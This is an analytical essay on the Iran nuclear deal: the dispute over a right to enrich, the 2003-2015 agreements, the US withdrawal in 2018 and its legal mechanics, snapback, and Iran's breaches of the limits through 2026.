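4. Iran's programme is peaceful, so Iran meets the article's condition that members act in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons.

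Belyea (2013), in *Stalled Iran Nuclear Talks Highlight Divergent Interpretation of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, describes three replies the United States could make to Iran's claim of a right to enrich. First, Article IV of the NPT does not mention enrichment, so a country that imports its fuel still has everything the treaty promises. Second, Iran may have lost the article's protection by seeking a weapon. Third, the article says only that nothing "in this Treaty" affects the right, so other law can still restrict it. Duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties, so the Security Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment would bind it even if the NPT granted the right explicitly.

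Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiators, argued mainly from the treaty's silence on enrichment. In October 2013 she told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Article IV "does not speak to enrichment, period", though she acknowledged that countries such as Japan and Germany had read a right into it. She said this had always been the American position. Foreign Policy In Focus quoted two critics, the Leveretts, who called that false and said Washington had originally read Article IV as covering a country's production of its own fuel under inspection. If they are right, that weakens the American reading, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties first understood it.

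The NPT's silence on a right to enrich also helps Iran. A senior US official said in a briefing quoted in Daily Alert's *U.S. Official* (2013) that Article IV "neither confers a right nor denies a right". States may generally do what no rule forbids, so even on the American reading the NPT left a member in good standing free to enrich under inspection. A recognised right would have gone further by making it harder for other governments to demand that Iran stop enriching or to punish it for refusing. Every other member of the treaty could have claimed the same right.

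The argument that Iran forfeited its right has some merit, because the IAEA found that Iran did weapons work before 2003. Iran Watch's *Iran Has No 'Inalienable' Right to Uranium Enrichment* adds that Washington has long interpreted the ban on "manufacture" of weapons to cover making and testing components. But no provision of the treaty permanently ends the right after a breach. The strongest legal obstacle was the Security Council's resolutions, which lapsed in January 2016. From then on, Iran could lawfully enrich within the deal's limits under either reading of Article IV.

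### The European deals of 2003 and 2004

From 2003 to 2015, European governments and later all six powers repeatedly acknowledged a right to nuclear energy in much the same words, although what they would accept on enrichment changed completely.

| Text | On rights | On enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran Declaration, October 2003 | A right "to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" | Suspended voluntarily, "as defined by the IAEA" |
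| Paris Agreement, November 2004 | "Iran's rights under the NPT" | Suspended voluntarily while talks lasted, with a list of the activities covered |
| European offer, August 2005 (Iran did not accept) | Rights under Article IV, including a right to nuclear power | A binding commitment not to enrich, with reviews every ten years |
| Interim deal, November 2013 | A "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" | "A mutually defined enrichment programme" within limits |
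| JCPOA, July 2015 | The same phrase | Capped, then growing into "a commercial programme" |

The Tehran Declaration, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence* (2003), left the IAEA to define what Iran had suspended. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, calls this a diplomatic fudge. Iran maintained that it could still make centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride gas, as long as it did not enrich the gas. The Europeans thought it had promised to stop making both, and the arrangement collapsed in less than a year. According to MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran said it had agreed only to a temporary suspension and that Europe had broken its own commitments.

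The Paris Agreement fixed that defect. Its text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives* (2004), lists the activities Iran would stop, from importing centrifuge components to running tests at a conversion plant. The list proved useful within days, when Iran asked to keep using up to 20 sets of centrifuge components for research, as Kerr (2004) reported in *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*. By the end of the month, Iran had agreed to put them under IAEA cameras and not to test them.

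The agreement did not specify how the suspension would end. A later settlement was to provide "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was peaceful. Two European diplomatic sources told Kerr that only a complete end to Iran's fuel production would satisfy their governments, while Iran's foreign ministry said that permanent suspension was "not negotiable". At home, Iranian officials stressed how little they had conceded. Hossein Mousavian, one of the negotiators, told the state news agency IRNA (2004) that the suspension was voluntary, served only to build confidence and created no legal obligation.

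In August 2005 the Europeans offered to guarantee Iran's supply of reactor fuel, backed by a reserve store, and to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. In return Iran would give up enrichment and stop building the Arak reactor, according to the summary circulated by the IAEA (2005). Iran had already decided to restart its conversion plant, and the suspension ended that month.

The Europeans wanted no enrichment in Iran, and Iran wanted some. Acton attributes the second failure, like the first, to vagueness, but clearer wording would only have exposed that disagreement sooner.

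### How Washington gave up on zero enrichment

The United States dropped its demand for zero enrichment because Iran's programme had grown while Washington held out for it. Secretary of State John Kerry said that Iran had 164 centrifuges in 2003, when the Bush administration did not take up an Iranian offer, and 19,000 ten years later (U.S. Department of State, *Secretary Kerry's Remarks After P5+1 Talks in Geneva*, 2013). William Burns, who led secret talks with Iran in Oman and elsewhere in 2013, wrote that Iran would have no enrichment in a perfect world, but that "we can't wish or bomb away" what its engineers knew (Burns 2015). A book extract in ThePrint adds that the other five powers already favoured allowing limited enrichment. Obama also believed that an attack would embolden Iran and give it a justification for seeking a bomb.

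Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, told Al-Monitor (2014) that the secret channel began after Obama sent word that he could accept a limited enrichment programme as part of "an otherwise acceptable deal". A White House spokeswoman later described the concession as a response to Iran, saying the administration would negotiate over enrichment only because Iran had publicly accepted strict limits and monitoring (The Forward, *Final Deal on Iran Could Include Capacity for Enrichment, White House Says*). Einhorn's account suggests that Obama was willing to accept enrichment before Iran accepted those limits, and that the details depended on Iran.

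Iran still wanted the powers to recognise its right in writing, and according to VOA this demand blocked an agreement in early November 2013. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif then said in Press TV's *Six powers must respect Iran enrichment right* (2013) that the right had "no need to be recognized", because Iran already held it under the NPT, and that he expected the powers only to respect it. On that view, Iran could sign a text that did not mention a right to enrich without losing anything.

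The parties reached the interim deal a week later, and each government explained it differently. Kerry told reporters that there was "no right to enrich within the four corners of the NPT" and that any enrichment would depend on mutual agreement. MEMRI reported that Zarif announced the same day that the powers had officially recognised Iran's right to enrich. President Hassan Rouhani was more candid, saying on television, "Whoever wants can make his own interpretation of this right," and pointing out that Iran would go on enriching, RFE/RL reported. Netanyahu complained that the powers had agreed to Iranian enrichment for the first time, against Security Council resolutions.

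Rouhani and Netanyahu had recognized that the real concession was the United States accepting enrichment in practice and withholding only the word "right". Sherman told the Senate committee that Obama's phrase, that Iranians could "access" peaceful nuclear energy, had been chosen just as carefully.

The 2015 agreement kept this arrangement. In one paragraph of the preface published by USIP, Iran "envisions" a programme that grows to commercial scale. In the next, the powers "envision" growing confidence that the programme is peaceful, so each side could quote its own paragraph at home.

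### The case made to Iranians

Rouhani had to persuade Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, who had the final say. Khamenei had allowed for compromise in a September 2013 speech about "heroic flexibility". Sherman told the senators she did not know how much authority Khamenei had given the negotiators. She suspected he had given them "enough rope" to reach a deal, and perhaps to take the blame if they failed.

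On the day of the interim deal, Rouhani wrote to Khamenei that the world's powers had acknowledged Iran's right to enrich and that the sanctions had begun to collapse. Khamenei's reply, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Supreme Leader's Response to President Rouhani's Letter on Nuclear Negotiations* (2013), thanked the negotiators for the achievements Rouhani had described but did not repeat his claim about the right to enrich.

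Rouhani wrote to Khamenei again when the limits took effect, listing eleven achievements (The Iran Primer, *Rouhani Letter to Khamenei on Nuclear Deal*, 2016). He did not mention the cap on centrifuges, and he presented several of Iran's concessions as gains. The deal required Iran to get rid of surplus enriched uranium and heavy water, and Rouhani wrote that Iran was joining the few countries that export such materials. He counted Iran's import of more than 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, the material it was due to receive in exchange for its enriched uranium, as an increase in strategic reserves. Iran had disabled the reactor core at Arak, and he wrote that the site would have a "modern and advanced reactor". He added that the powers had tried and failed to end enrichment and close Fordow.

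Some of this was spin, but the claim about enrichment was true. Iran was still running 5,060 centrifuges, with the consent of governments that had once demanded it run none.

Hardliners called the deal a surrender. In the parliamentary debate of October 2015 some of them threatened and cursed Zarif, according to EA WorldView (2015). Parliament approved the deal by 161 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions, as JNS's *Khamenei Approves Iran Nuclear Deal, With Conditions* reports. Khamenei gave his own approval on 21 October in a letter that complained of the text's "numerous ambiguities and structural weaknesses". The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal* gives his nine conditions, which included these:

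- For eight years, any new sanctions by the other parties, even over terrorism or human rights, would violate the deal, and Iran would have to stop carrying it out.
- Iran would not begin rebuilding Arak or exchanging its uranium until the IAEA had closed its inquiry into past weapons work.
- Officials would draw up a 15-year plan for reaching 190,000 SWU, about 40 times the annual capacity of the centrifuges permitted in the first ten years.
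- Iran would not accept the other side's interpretation of ambiguous passages.

Khamenei's condition on sanctions contradicted the deal, and Iran observed its enrichment limits even though Washington kept penalising terrorism and missile work. The conditions seem to have mattered more in domestic politics. They let Khamenei approve the deal without vouching for it, so that he could blame the negotiators or the Americans if it failed. Rouhani played the conditions down in his reply and spoke of a "win-win" strategy (Al-Monitor, 2015). Ali Reza Zakani, a hardline member of parliament, said both supporters and opponents must now treat the letter as "the ultimate arbiter" (Critical Threats).

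It is less clear what ordinary Iranians thought. In Inter Press Service's *Historic Iran Deal Aims at Final Nuclear Resolution* (2013), Farideh Farhi, a scholar who had spent several months in the country, described "a sigh of relief for most Iranians" after the interim deal. She thought they had feared more hardship and eventually war. One Iranian who contacted RFE/RL's Persian service asked the government to "please make goods cheaper". These are impressions rather than measurements of opinion, but they concern prices and war, not Article IV.

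### Whether the framing made the limits acceptable

Rights language alone cannot explain the deal, because in 2005 Iran refused a European offer that included much the same language, along with fuel and trade. In 2013 Iran got permission to keep enriching, which the 2005 offer had not included. Presenting the limits as respecting a right to enrich worked because Rouhani could point to centrifuges that were still running.

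Economic pressure is the most obvious rival explanation. Kerry said that sanctions had brought Iran to the talks, but as an American official he had an incentive to say so. Khamenei had the opposite incentive, yet he wrote in his letter of approval that Iran had agreed to negotiate "basically" to have the sanctions removed. This is good evidence that sanctions got Iran to negotiate, but they do not explain the terms the two sides agreed on, since Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges while the sanctions were tightening.

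In a speech published by USIP, Rouhani credited his own election, dating the path to a settlement from the day of the vote, 14 June 2013. But US officials told Al-Monitor (2013) that Burns's secret channel was open before then, although it gained momentum after Obama and Rouhani exchanged letters that August. Rouhani had also led the Iranian delegation that met the European ministers in May 2005, three months before the offer that Iran refused. His election probably sped up the talks and made Iran's promises easier to believe, but it does not show that he could have accepted zero enrichment.

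The 2025 talks are a useful comparison because the United States combined heavy pressure with a demand for zero enrichment. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks* (2025), Khamenei agreed to negotiate after advisers warned him that further sanctions and military strikes could bring down the regime. Iran offered to return temporarily to 3.67 per cent enrichment, and later to send its highly enriched uranium abroad, in exchange for sanctions relief. It also proposed a joint enrichment venture with Arab states and American investment.

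Washington insisted on zero enrichment through five rounds of talks. In early June it reportedly offered to let Iran enrich on a limited basis until a regional consortium was ready, but within days it again insisted on no enrichment at any level. Iran rejected the offer, and Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next scheduled round.

The war that followed did not change Iran's position. In Iran International's *America seeks dictation not real talks, Iran's Foreign Minister says* (2025), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran had spent 20 years on enrichment and lost scientists over it, and that nobody would now accept zero enrichment. He wanted "a fair and balanced deal, not a one-sided deal". By "one-sided" he evidently meant unfair, since Iran was again offering to limit only itself.

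Pressure therefore brought Iran to negotiate in both periods, but it produced an agreement only when Iran could keep some enrichment. The comparison is imperfect because by 2025 Iran had already seen the United States abandon one deal, and Israel cut the talks short. Even so, allowing enrichment in practice looks close to necessary for a deal. The language of rights probably made such a deal easier to defend in Tehran, though its separate effect cannot be measured.

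### What to spell out and what to leave unsaid

Acton concludes from this history that vague agreements with Iran fail and precise ones succeed, even when they permit more than one would like. He contrasts the deals of 2003 and 2004 with the 159 detailed pages of the JCPOA. The right to enrich seems to be a counterexample, because trying to settle it held up the talks in November 2013 and avoiding the question let them succeed.

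In 2003 the parties had not agreed on what Iran must do, so whenever it made centrifuge parts, one side saw a breach and the other did not. In 2015 they agreed on Iran's conduct in great detail and left open only whether it had a right to enrich under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An inspector could count 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, and a bank could finance a shipment of oil, without taking a view on that right. Leaving a legal question open is fairly safe when every party can carry out all its duties without an answer.

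The parties had only postponed the dispute over whether Iran had a right to enrich. Because most of the limits were temporary, the parties were likely to face it again when they discussed what should follow. When talks resumed in 2025, Iran again claimed a sovereign right to enrich, and the United States again demanded that it stop.

The memorandum of June 2026 is also vague about conduct. Iran promises to maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program", which the text does not define. Acton asked whether Iran could dig out enriched uranium buried by the bombing and call it environmental clean-up. The two governments agreed only "to discuss the issue of enrichment", with sixty days to reach a final agreement. Trump's stated goal was a long suspension of enrichment, but Acton thought this wording was no more likely to achieve that than the "objective guarantees" of 2004. An American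 official replied to such criticism that the understandings between the two sides mattered more than the document. Acton thought Iran would almost certainly ignore any promise that was not in writing.

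## How the United States could leave, and why it did in 2018

If a government can easily abandon a written promise, the other side will discount it from the start, even if the promise is sincere. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and it can prevent a deal that would leave both sides better off. A party that doubts the other will keep its word tends to ask for payment in advance and avoid concessions it could not undo. Iran's terms fit this pattern, since Iran got its frozen money at once and kept some 13,000 spare centrifuges in storage.

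Each side of the JCPOA had a reason to cheat or quit once the other had done its part. The negotiators relied on inspectors, a year of warning and a way to restore UN sanctions that China and Russia could not block to deter Iran, but they did very little to deter the United States. Iran could threaten to resume enrichment and the other powers could protest, but none of them could damage the American economy as sanctions had damaged Iran's.

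### A political commitment resting on waivers

In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement also binds the country, but the president makes it on some other authority, such as an existing statute. A political commitment is not legally binding, though breaking one can do other harm. In a Congressional Research Service report, *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, Mulligan (2018) notes that well over 90 per cent of binding US agreements have not been treaties. Obama was therefore doing something ordinary when he avoided a Senate vote on a treaty, but making no binding agreement at all was more unusual for something this important.

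Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked the State Department why the copy of the JCPOA sent to Congress had no signatures. The department replied in November 2015 that the JCPOA "is not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document". According to the letter, as quoted in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015), the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's knowing that the United States could restore and increase its sanctions. Both of these restrain Iran, and the department named nothing that would restrain a later American president. Trump ordered an end to American participation in May 2018, in a document addressed to Pompeo, who was by then secretary of state.

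The waivers made leaving easy in practice. Obama did not need Congress to change any law, because it had already given the president discretion to waive the sanctions. Weybrecht pointed out that because the law had not changed, a successor could use the same discretion to apply the sanctions again. Another president could also issue new executive orders to replace the ones Obama had revoked.

In March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*). Zarif called the letter a propaganda ploy and replied that revoking an agreement this way would be a "blatant violation of international law" (Rome 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*). He might have been right about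 a binding agreement, but the one he concluded that July was not binding, at least on the American reading, so the senators' warning proved more accurate.

### The review law and the vote in Congress

The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (INARA), which became law that May, gave Congress a say in the deal. The president had to send any agreement to Congress within five days of reaching it, with an assessment of how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance. Congress then had 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September, as this one did. During the review, the president could not waive statutory sanctions.

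Congress could enact a resolution of approval, a resolution of disapproval, or neither. The president could grant sanctions relief unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval. The law stated that the agreement did not need a vote to begin.

The deal could therefore go ahead if Congress did nothing. If Congress passed a resolution of disapproval, Obama could veto it, and opponents would then have needed two thirds of both houses to override him. A treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate.

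Opponents of the deal could not get a resolution of disapproval through the Senate, so the president had nothing to veto. On 10 September 2015 they needed 60 votes to end debate and got 58, from all 54 Republicans and four Democrats (Davenport 2015, *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*). Two more attempts failed before the review period ended on 17 September. The House voted instead on a resolution of approval and rejected it by 269 to 162, but the defeat had no legal effect.

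With those numbers, opponents could not have overridden a veto, since 58 senators and 269 representatives are both short of two thirds. But the deal would have failed as a treaty, because it had at most 42 supporters in the Senate and would have needed 67. A majority in each house opposed the deal, and the next president belonged to the party that had opposed it almost unanimously.

INARA also gave later presidents a regular occasion to reconsider the deal. Every 90 days, the president had to say whether he could certify four things: that Iran was fully implementing the deal, that it had committed no uncorrected material breach, that it had not significantly advanced a weapons programme, and that suspending sanctions was vital to American security and "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. If he could not, Congress could restore the sanctions through a fast-track procedure.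 Trump refused to certify in October 2017 because of the last condition, which concerns whether the bargain was a good one. Congress did not restore the sanctions, which left the decision to him.

### Whether ratification would have prevented the exit

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama helped bring about the withdrawal by not seeking approval from Congress and by leaving out the usual formalities of an executive agreement, such as signatures. Leaving a ratified treaty would probably have been politically harder, because ratification would have required the support of many Republicans, who would then have had a stake in the deal. But American law would not have stopped a determined president from withdrawing.

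Presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate in the nineteenth century, but increasingly did so alone in the twentieth. Courts gave little help to legislators who objected. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, nine senators and sixteen representatives sued him. A district court agreed with them, but an appeals court did not, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought politicians should settle the dispute. In 2002 a court dismissed a similar suit by 32 representatives over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Mulligan cites a State Department list of 23 treaties that presidents ended between 1980 and 2002.

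The United States also decided to end a treaty with Iran that the Senate had consented to, the 1955 friendship treaty. Iran sued the United States under that treaty at the International Court of Justice in July 2018. The court's *Annexes to the Application Instituting Proceedings* (2018) includes the treaty. In October the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods and aircraft safety parts from its sanctions, and the same day Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the treaty.

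A statute would have been more durable, because a president cannot repeal one. If Congress had repealed the sanctions laws, Trump could not have revived them by letting a waiver lapse. He could still have imposed sanctions under general emergency powers, on which earlier presidents had partly based their sanctions orders. Congress could also have forbidden withdrawal without its consent. No court has ruled on a president who left a treaty against an express law, but Mulligan thinks the president's authority might then be at its weakest. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in leaving even a political agreement like the JCPOA. Presidents have not accepted this proposal.

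The JCPOA had no withdrawal clause and no notice period. A required notice period might have been the most useful addition in a binding agreement. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, which Obama had also not submitted to the Senate. Under that agreement's terms, Trump could not complete the withdrawal until November 2020, and his officials said they would follow the timetable.

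Some lawyers thought that UN Security Council Resolution 2231 made the deal legally binding, which it was not on its own. In the resolution, the Council "decides" that the old UN sanctions end, which is the wording it uses to bind members. But it only "calls upon" states to support carrying out the rest of the deal and to avoid undermining it. Lawyers disagree about whether "calls upon" creates an obligation. The International Court of Justice treated the phrase as binding in a 1971 opinion on South Africa, but because of the context and not the words. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) found no clear answer. Even if the resolution was binding, American courts would probably not have enforced it against a president.

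### The dispute procedure and snapback

The parties to the deal, the E3/EU+3 and Iran, agreed on a way to handle complaints. Paragraph 36 covers how they handle a complaint among themselves, and paragraph 37 and Resolution 2231 cover what happens at the Security Council.

1. A party that thinks another is not meeting its commitments refers the matter to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to settle it.
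2. If that fails, any party can send it to the foreign ministers, who also have 15 days. At the same time, or instead, either side of the dispute can ask for the opinion of a three-member Advisory Board. Each side appoints one member and the third is independent. The opinion is not binding.
3. The Joint Commission takes up to five days to consider the Board's opinion.
4. If the complaining party is still not satisfied, and considers the failure to be "significant non-performance", it can stop performing some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
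5. The Council has 30 days from the notification to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
6. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The whole sequence takes up to 65 days, unless the parties agree to extend the first two stages. The deal does not define "significant non-performance", so the complaining party decides whether it applies.

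Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. Imposing sanctions ordinarily requires a resolution, so China or Russia could have protected Iran by vetoing it. Under the deal, however, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. The United States could therefore restore them even if the other fourteen members voted to keep them lifted.

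The rule had three limits. The state that complained could stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the problem was solved. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that were lawful when signed. The power would expire with the resolution in October 2025.

### Whom the procedure protected

Formally, Iran had the same right to complain as the other participants. It could take the United States to the Joint Commission, ask for an Advisory Board and wait out the 35 days. It could even notify the Security Council, since the resolution gives that right to any "participant State". But the Council's procedure could only restore sanctions on Iran.

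Iran's only remaining remedy was to stop keeping its own limits. But if it answered an American breach by enriching more, France, Germany or the United Kingdom could declare this significant non-performance, which would bring back the UN sanctions on top of the American ones. Iran could therefore end up worse off by using its remedy than by tolerating the breach.

For the powers, snapback was strong but clumsy. It restored all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had said that it would then stop meeting its own commitments, so a government that triggered it would probably lose the nuclear limits as well. No government would have done that over a small breach, such as a tonne of surplus heavy water. Snapback was well designed to deter gross cheating, which is what the negotiators feared in 2015.

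### The decision of 8 May 2018

When Trump last renewed the waivers, in January 2018, he set a deadline of 12 May for fixing the deal. European governments made a final effort to persuade him to stay and build on the agreement (Finnegan 2018, *Trump announces US withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal*, ABC News), but he withdrew on 8 May, four days before the deadline.

In his Trump speech of 8 May he gave these main reasons:

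- **Sunsets.** He called the expiry dates "totally unacceptable" and said that Iran could fully comply and still be close to a bomb in a short time.
- **Inspections.** He said the deal could not adequately prevent, detect or punish cheating, and gave inspectors no unqualified right to enter military sites.
- **Missiles.** The deal did not cover the ballistic missiles that could carry a warhead.
- **Regional conduct.** It did nothing about Iran's support for armed groups, and he said that Iran's military budget had grown by almost 40 per cent since the agreement.

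He also argued that Iran's neighbours would seek their own weapons before the limits ran out, and that the archive Israel had published proved Iran had negotiated in bad faith.

None of the four is a claim that Iran had broken the limits. At the time, neither the IAEA nor Trump's own intelligence director reported a breach. INARA required the president to tell Congress within ten days about any potentially significant breach, and Mulligan, writing four days before the withdrawal, found that Trump had sent no such report. *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Ceasing United States Participation* (Trump, 2018), the order Trump signed after the speech, comes closest to accusing Iran of a breach. It cites the two heavy-water overruns of 2016 and Iran's public statements that it would keep inspectors out of military sites. Iran had corrected the overruns long ago, and its statements had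 not kept the IAEA out of any place it needed to visit.

Trump could have tried to restore UN sanctions through snapback while the United States was still in the deal. He would have needed to file a formal complaint and claim significant non-performance by Iran, which would have been hard to support, but other governments could not have outvoted the United States at the final stage. He restored the American sanctions instead, and ordered officials to put the cost of cancelling business mainly on "Iran or the Iranian counterparty". The UN procedure, by contrast, was meant to protect people with existing contracts.

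Defenders of the deal answered each reason for leaving. The cap on centrifuges had more than seven years left and the limit on uranium more than twelve, so the sunsets did not require leaving in 2018. Leaving would not limit Iran's missiles, and the United States could already punish missile work and support for armed groups without breaking the agreement. The inspections were stricter than in any other country, and leaving could only put them at risk.

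These replies work against the speech Trump gave, but they are weaker against a different argument for leaving, which does not depend on Iran having cheated. That argument is that if the United States stayed until 2025, it would have to seek longer limits from a stronger Iran. Snapback and the centrifuge cap would both expire within eight years. Meanwhile, European companies would build factories in Iran, and their governments would grow less willing to restore sanctions. The United States would be in a better position to demand longer limits early, while Iran was still about a year from a bomb's worth of uranium and its economy was weak. It would not need much help from other countries, because foreign banks would obey American sanctions to keep their access to the dollar.

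Trump expected this pressure to bring Iran back to negotiations. He said its leaders would refuse at first but would come to want "a new and lasting deal". The White House's *President Trump Says the Iran Deal is Defective at Its Core* said a new agreement would require real commitments. The White House also published statements from supporters, including Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, who said "we can and must do better".

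The argument about time is sound, but the plan built on it had two weaknesses that made a better deal harder to get. First, the United States demanded much more. The White House wanted Iran to stop developing nuclear-capable missiles, abandon its allied militias, end cyber-attacks and release foreign detainees, as well as never build a bomb. Second, Iran had less reason to trust an American promise of sanctions relief, since it had just seen one president cancel another's relief while it was keeping to its limits. A negotiator could have used the threat of leaving to press for an extension of the limits, but Trump could no longer use that threat once he had left. He had no new agreement with Iran when his term ended in January 2021.

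The United States lost little in the short run by leaving. The other parties stayed in the deal, and they had some history of resisting American sanctions on their companies. In 1982 the United States imposed restrictions over a Siberian gas pipeline, and European protests led it to withdraw them within the year. In 1996 the EU forbade its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It also opened a trade case over the American law on Cuba, and the United States promised waivers to settle the case. By 2018, however, large European banks had more to fear from the US Treasury than from the EU.

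### The attempt to trigger snapback in 2020

Two years later the Trump administration did try to use the UN procedure. The Security Council's restrictions on arms sales to Iran were due to expire in October 2020. On 14 August the United States proposed extending them, but only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting for the proposal. China and Russia voted against, and eleven members abstained. On 20 August Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, which was easier to argue by then because Iran had been exceeding its limits for a year.

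The dispute was over whether the United States could still send such a notification. Pompeo's lawyers argued that it could, because paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants" and nothing in the resolution removes a country that stops taking part. The other governments thought that the United States could not use a right reserved for participants after Trump had signed an order headed "Ceasing United States Participation". The United States had also not gone through the dispute procedure of paragraph 36.

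The American reading of paragraph 10 was arguable, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the notification. Indonesia's ambassador, who held the presidency that month, said there was no consensus and he could take no further action. No one put a resolution to continue the relief to a vote, so the United States had nothing to veto. It announced on 19 September that the UN sanctions were back. Almost no other government agreed, and in February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the claim.

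The drafters made sure that no majority could outvote a country that triggered snapback, but they did not plan for the Security Council refusing to recognise the trigger. Trump's withdrawal in 2018 gave the other members a respectable reason to refuse. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure in 2025.

### Iran's demand for a guarantee

The Biden administration opened talks in 2021 to bring both countries back into the deal. Iran wanted an assurance that the next president would not leave again. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, later said in an interview quoted by the Washington Examiner that the Iranians "wanted some kind of guarantee", perhaps approval by Congress as a treaty. He called that "incredibly hard to do with our politics". American officials told Iran that no president could bind his successors to stay in the deal.

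They were telling the truth, and the 2015 vote shows how far short a treaty would have fallen of the 67 senators it needed. Even if Biden had won that many, the Taiwan and missile-defence cases suggest that a later president could have left anyway. So Iran was asking for something that Washington could not deliver and that would have protected Iran only partly. The request was understandable, because in the first deal Iran had given up its uranium stock and gained about two years of oil sales, and potential investors had learned that an American election could bring sanctions back.

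Iran rejected a draft agreement in 2022, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024), and the three European governments say it turned down a negotiated outcome twice that year. The lack of a binding US guarantee was one obstacle among several. Iran also wanted the IAEA to drop its questions about undeclared uranium, and its programme was much larger than in 2015, so it had more to give up. But the lack of a guarantee affected how much it was willing to give up. If no law could hold the United States to its promises, Iran's best protection was the ability to restart its programme quickly, and the other side wanted it to surrender that ability.

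## What happened to the limits after the withdrawal, 2018 to 2026

The United States withdrew in May 2018, ending the exchange of limits for sanctions relief. Iran, the Europeans, China and Russia remained parties to the agreement, which stayed formally in force until October 2025. By then Iran had exceeded nearly every limit in it, and bombing had left inspectors without access to Iran's enriched uranium.

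### The sanctions return and Europe tries to replace the relief

The United States restored its sanctions in two stages. On 7 August 2018 it again penalised foreigners for dealing in Iran's currency, precious metals and cars. On 5 November it did the same for oil, shipping, insurance and the central bank. Washington let eight of Iran's oil customers, including China, India and Japan, keep buying reduced amounts without penalty until early May 2019. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to about one million by the end of the year, and to less than half a million in the second half of 2019. They later recovered to about 1.5 million, mostly because small Chinese refineries bought the oil at a discount.

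The EU responded in August 2018 by extending its 1996 blocking statute to the restored sanctions, which made it illegal for European companies to obey them without permission. But companies could say they were leaving Iran for commercial reasons, and they feared losing the American market more than a penalty at home. The oil company Total left, Peugeot and Renault halted their projects, and SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks that November.

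In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a payment company, INSTEX, meant to let trade with Iran continue without money crossing Iran's border. For example, if a German firm sold €1 million of medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought €1 million of Iranian pistachios, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller. A partner body in Tehran would arrange for the Iranian importer to pay the Iranian exporter.

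INSTEX could work only if Europe bought about as much from Iran as it sold there, and without oil, Europe bought little. The three governments also began with food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical supplies in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

Iran kept to its nuclear limits for a little over a year after the withdrawal. It probably hoped that Europe would make up some of the lost trade and that American voters would replace Trump in 2020.

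### Iran exceeds the limits

On 8 May 2019, the anniversary of the withdrawal, President Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. He gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking. Iran passed the 300 kg stockpile limit on 1 July and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit a week later, when it began enriching to about 4.5 per cent. It took a further step roughly every two months, expanding its work on newer centrifuges in September, putting uranium into the centrifuges at Fordow in November, and dropping the cap on centrifuge numbers in January 2020. The Iran Primer describes the early steps as "incremental and calibrated". Inspectors could still see everything, and Iran could have reversed most of the steps within months.

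Iran moved past the limits faster after attackers assassinated the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Iran blamed Israel, and its parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came quickly. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent in April, days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz.

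Iran has argued, in comments that the IAEA circulated, that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent and that inspectors were monitoring the material. Both points are correct, but the JCPOA did prohibit enrichment to that level. The three European governments told the IAEA's Board in November 2024 that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

The table shows how the stock grew and breakout time shrank. The stock figures come from the IAEA and count only the uranium in the gas. Measured that way, the deal's limit was about 203 kg. The breakout times are estimates by American officials and outside experts.

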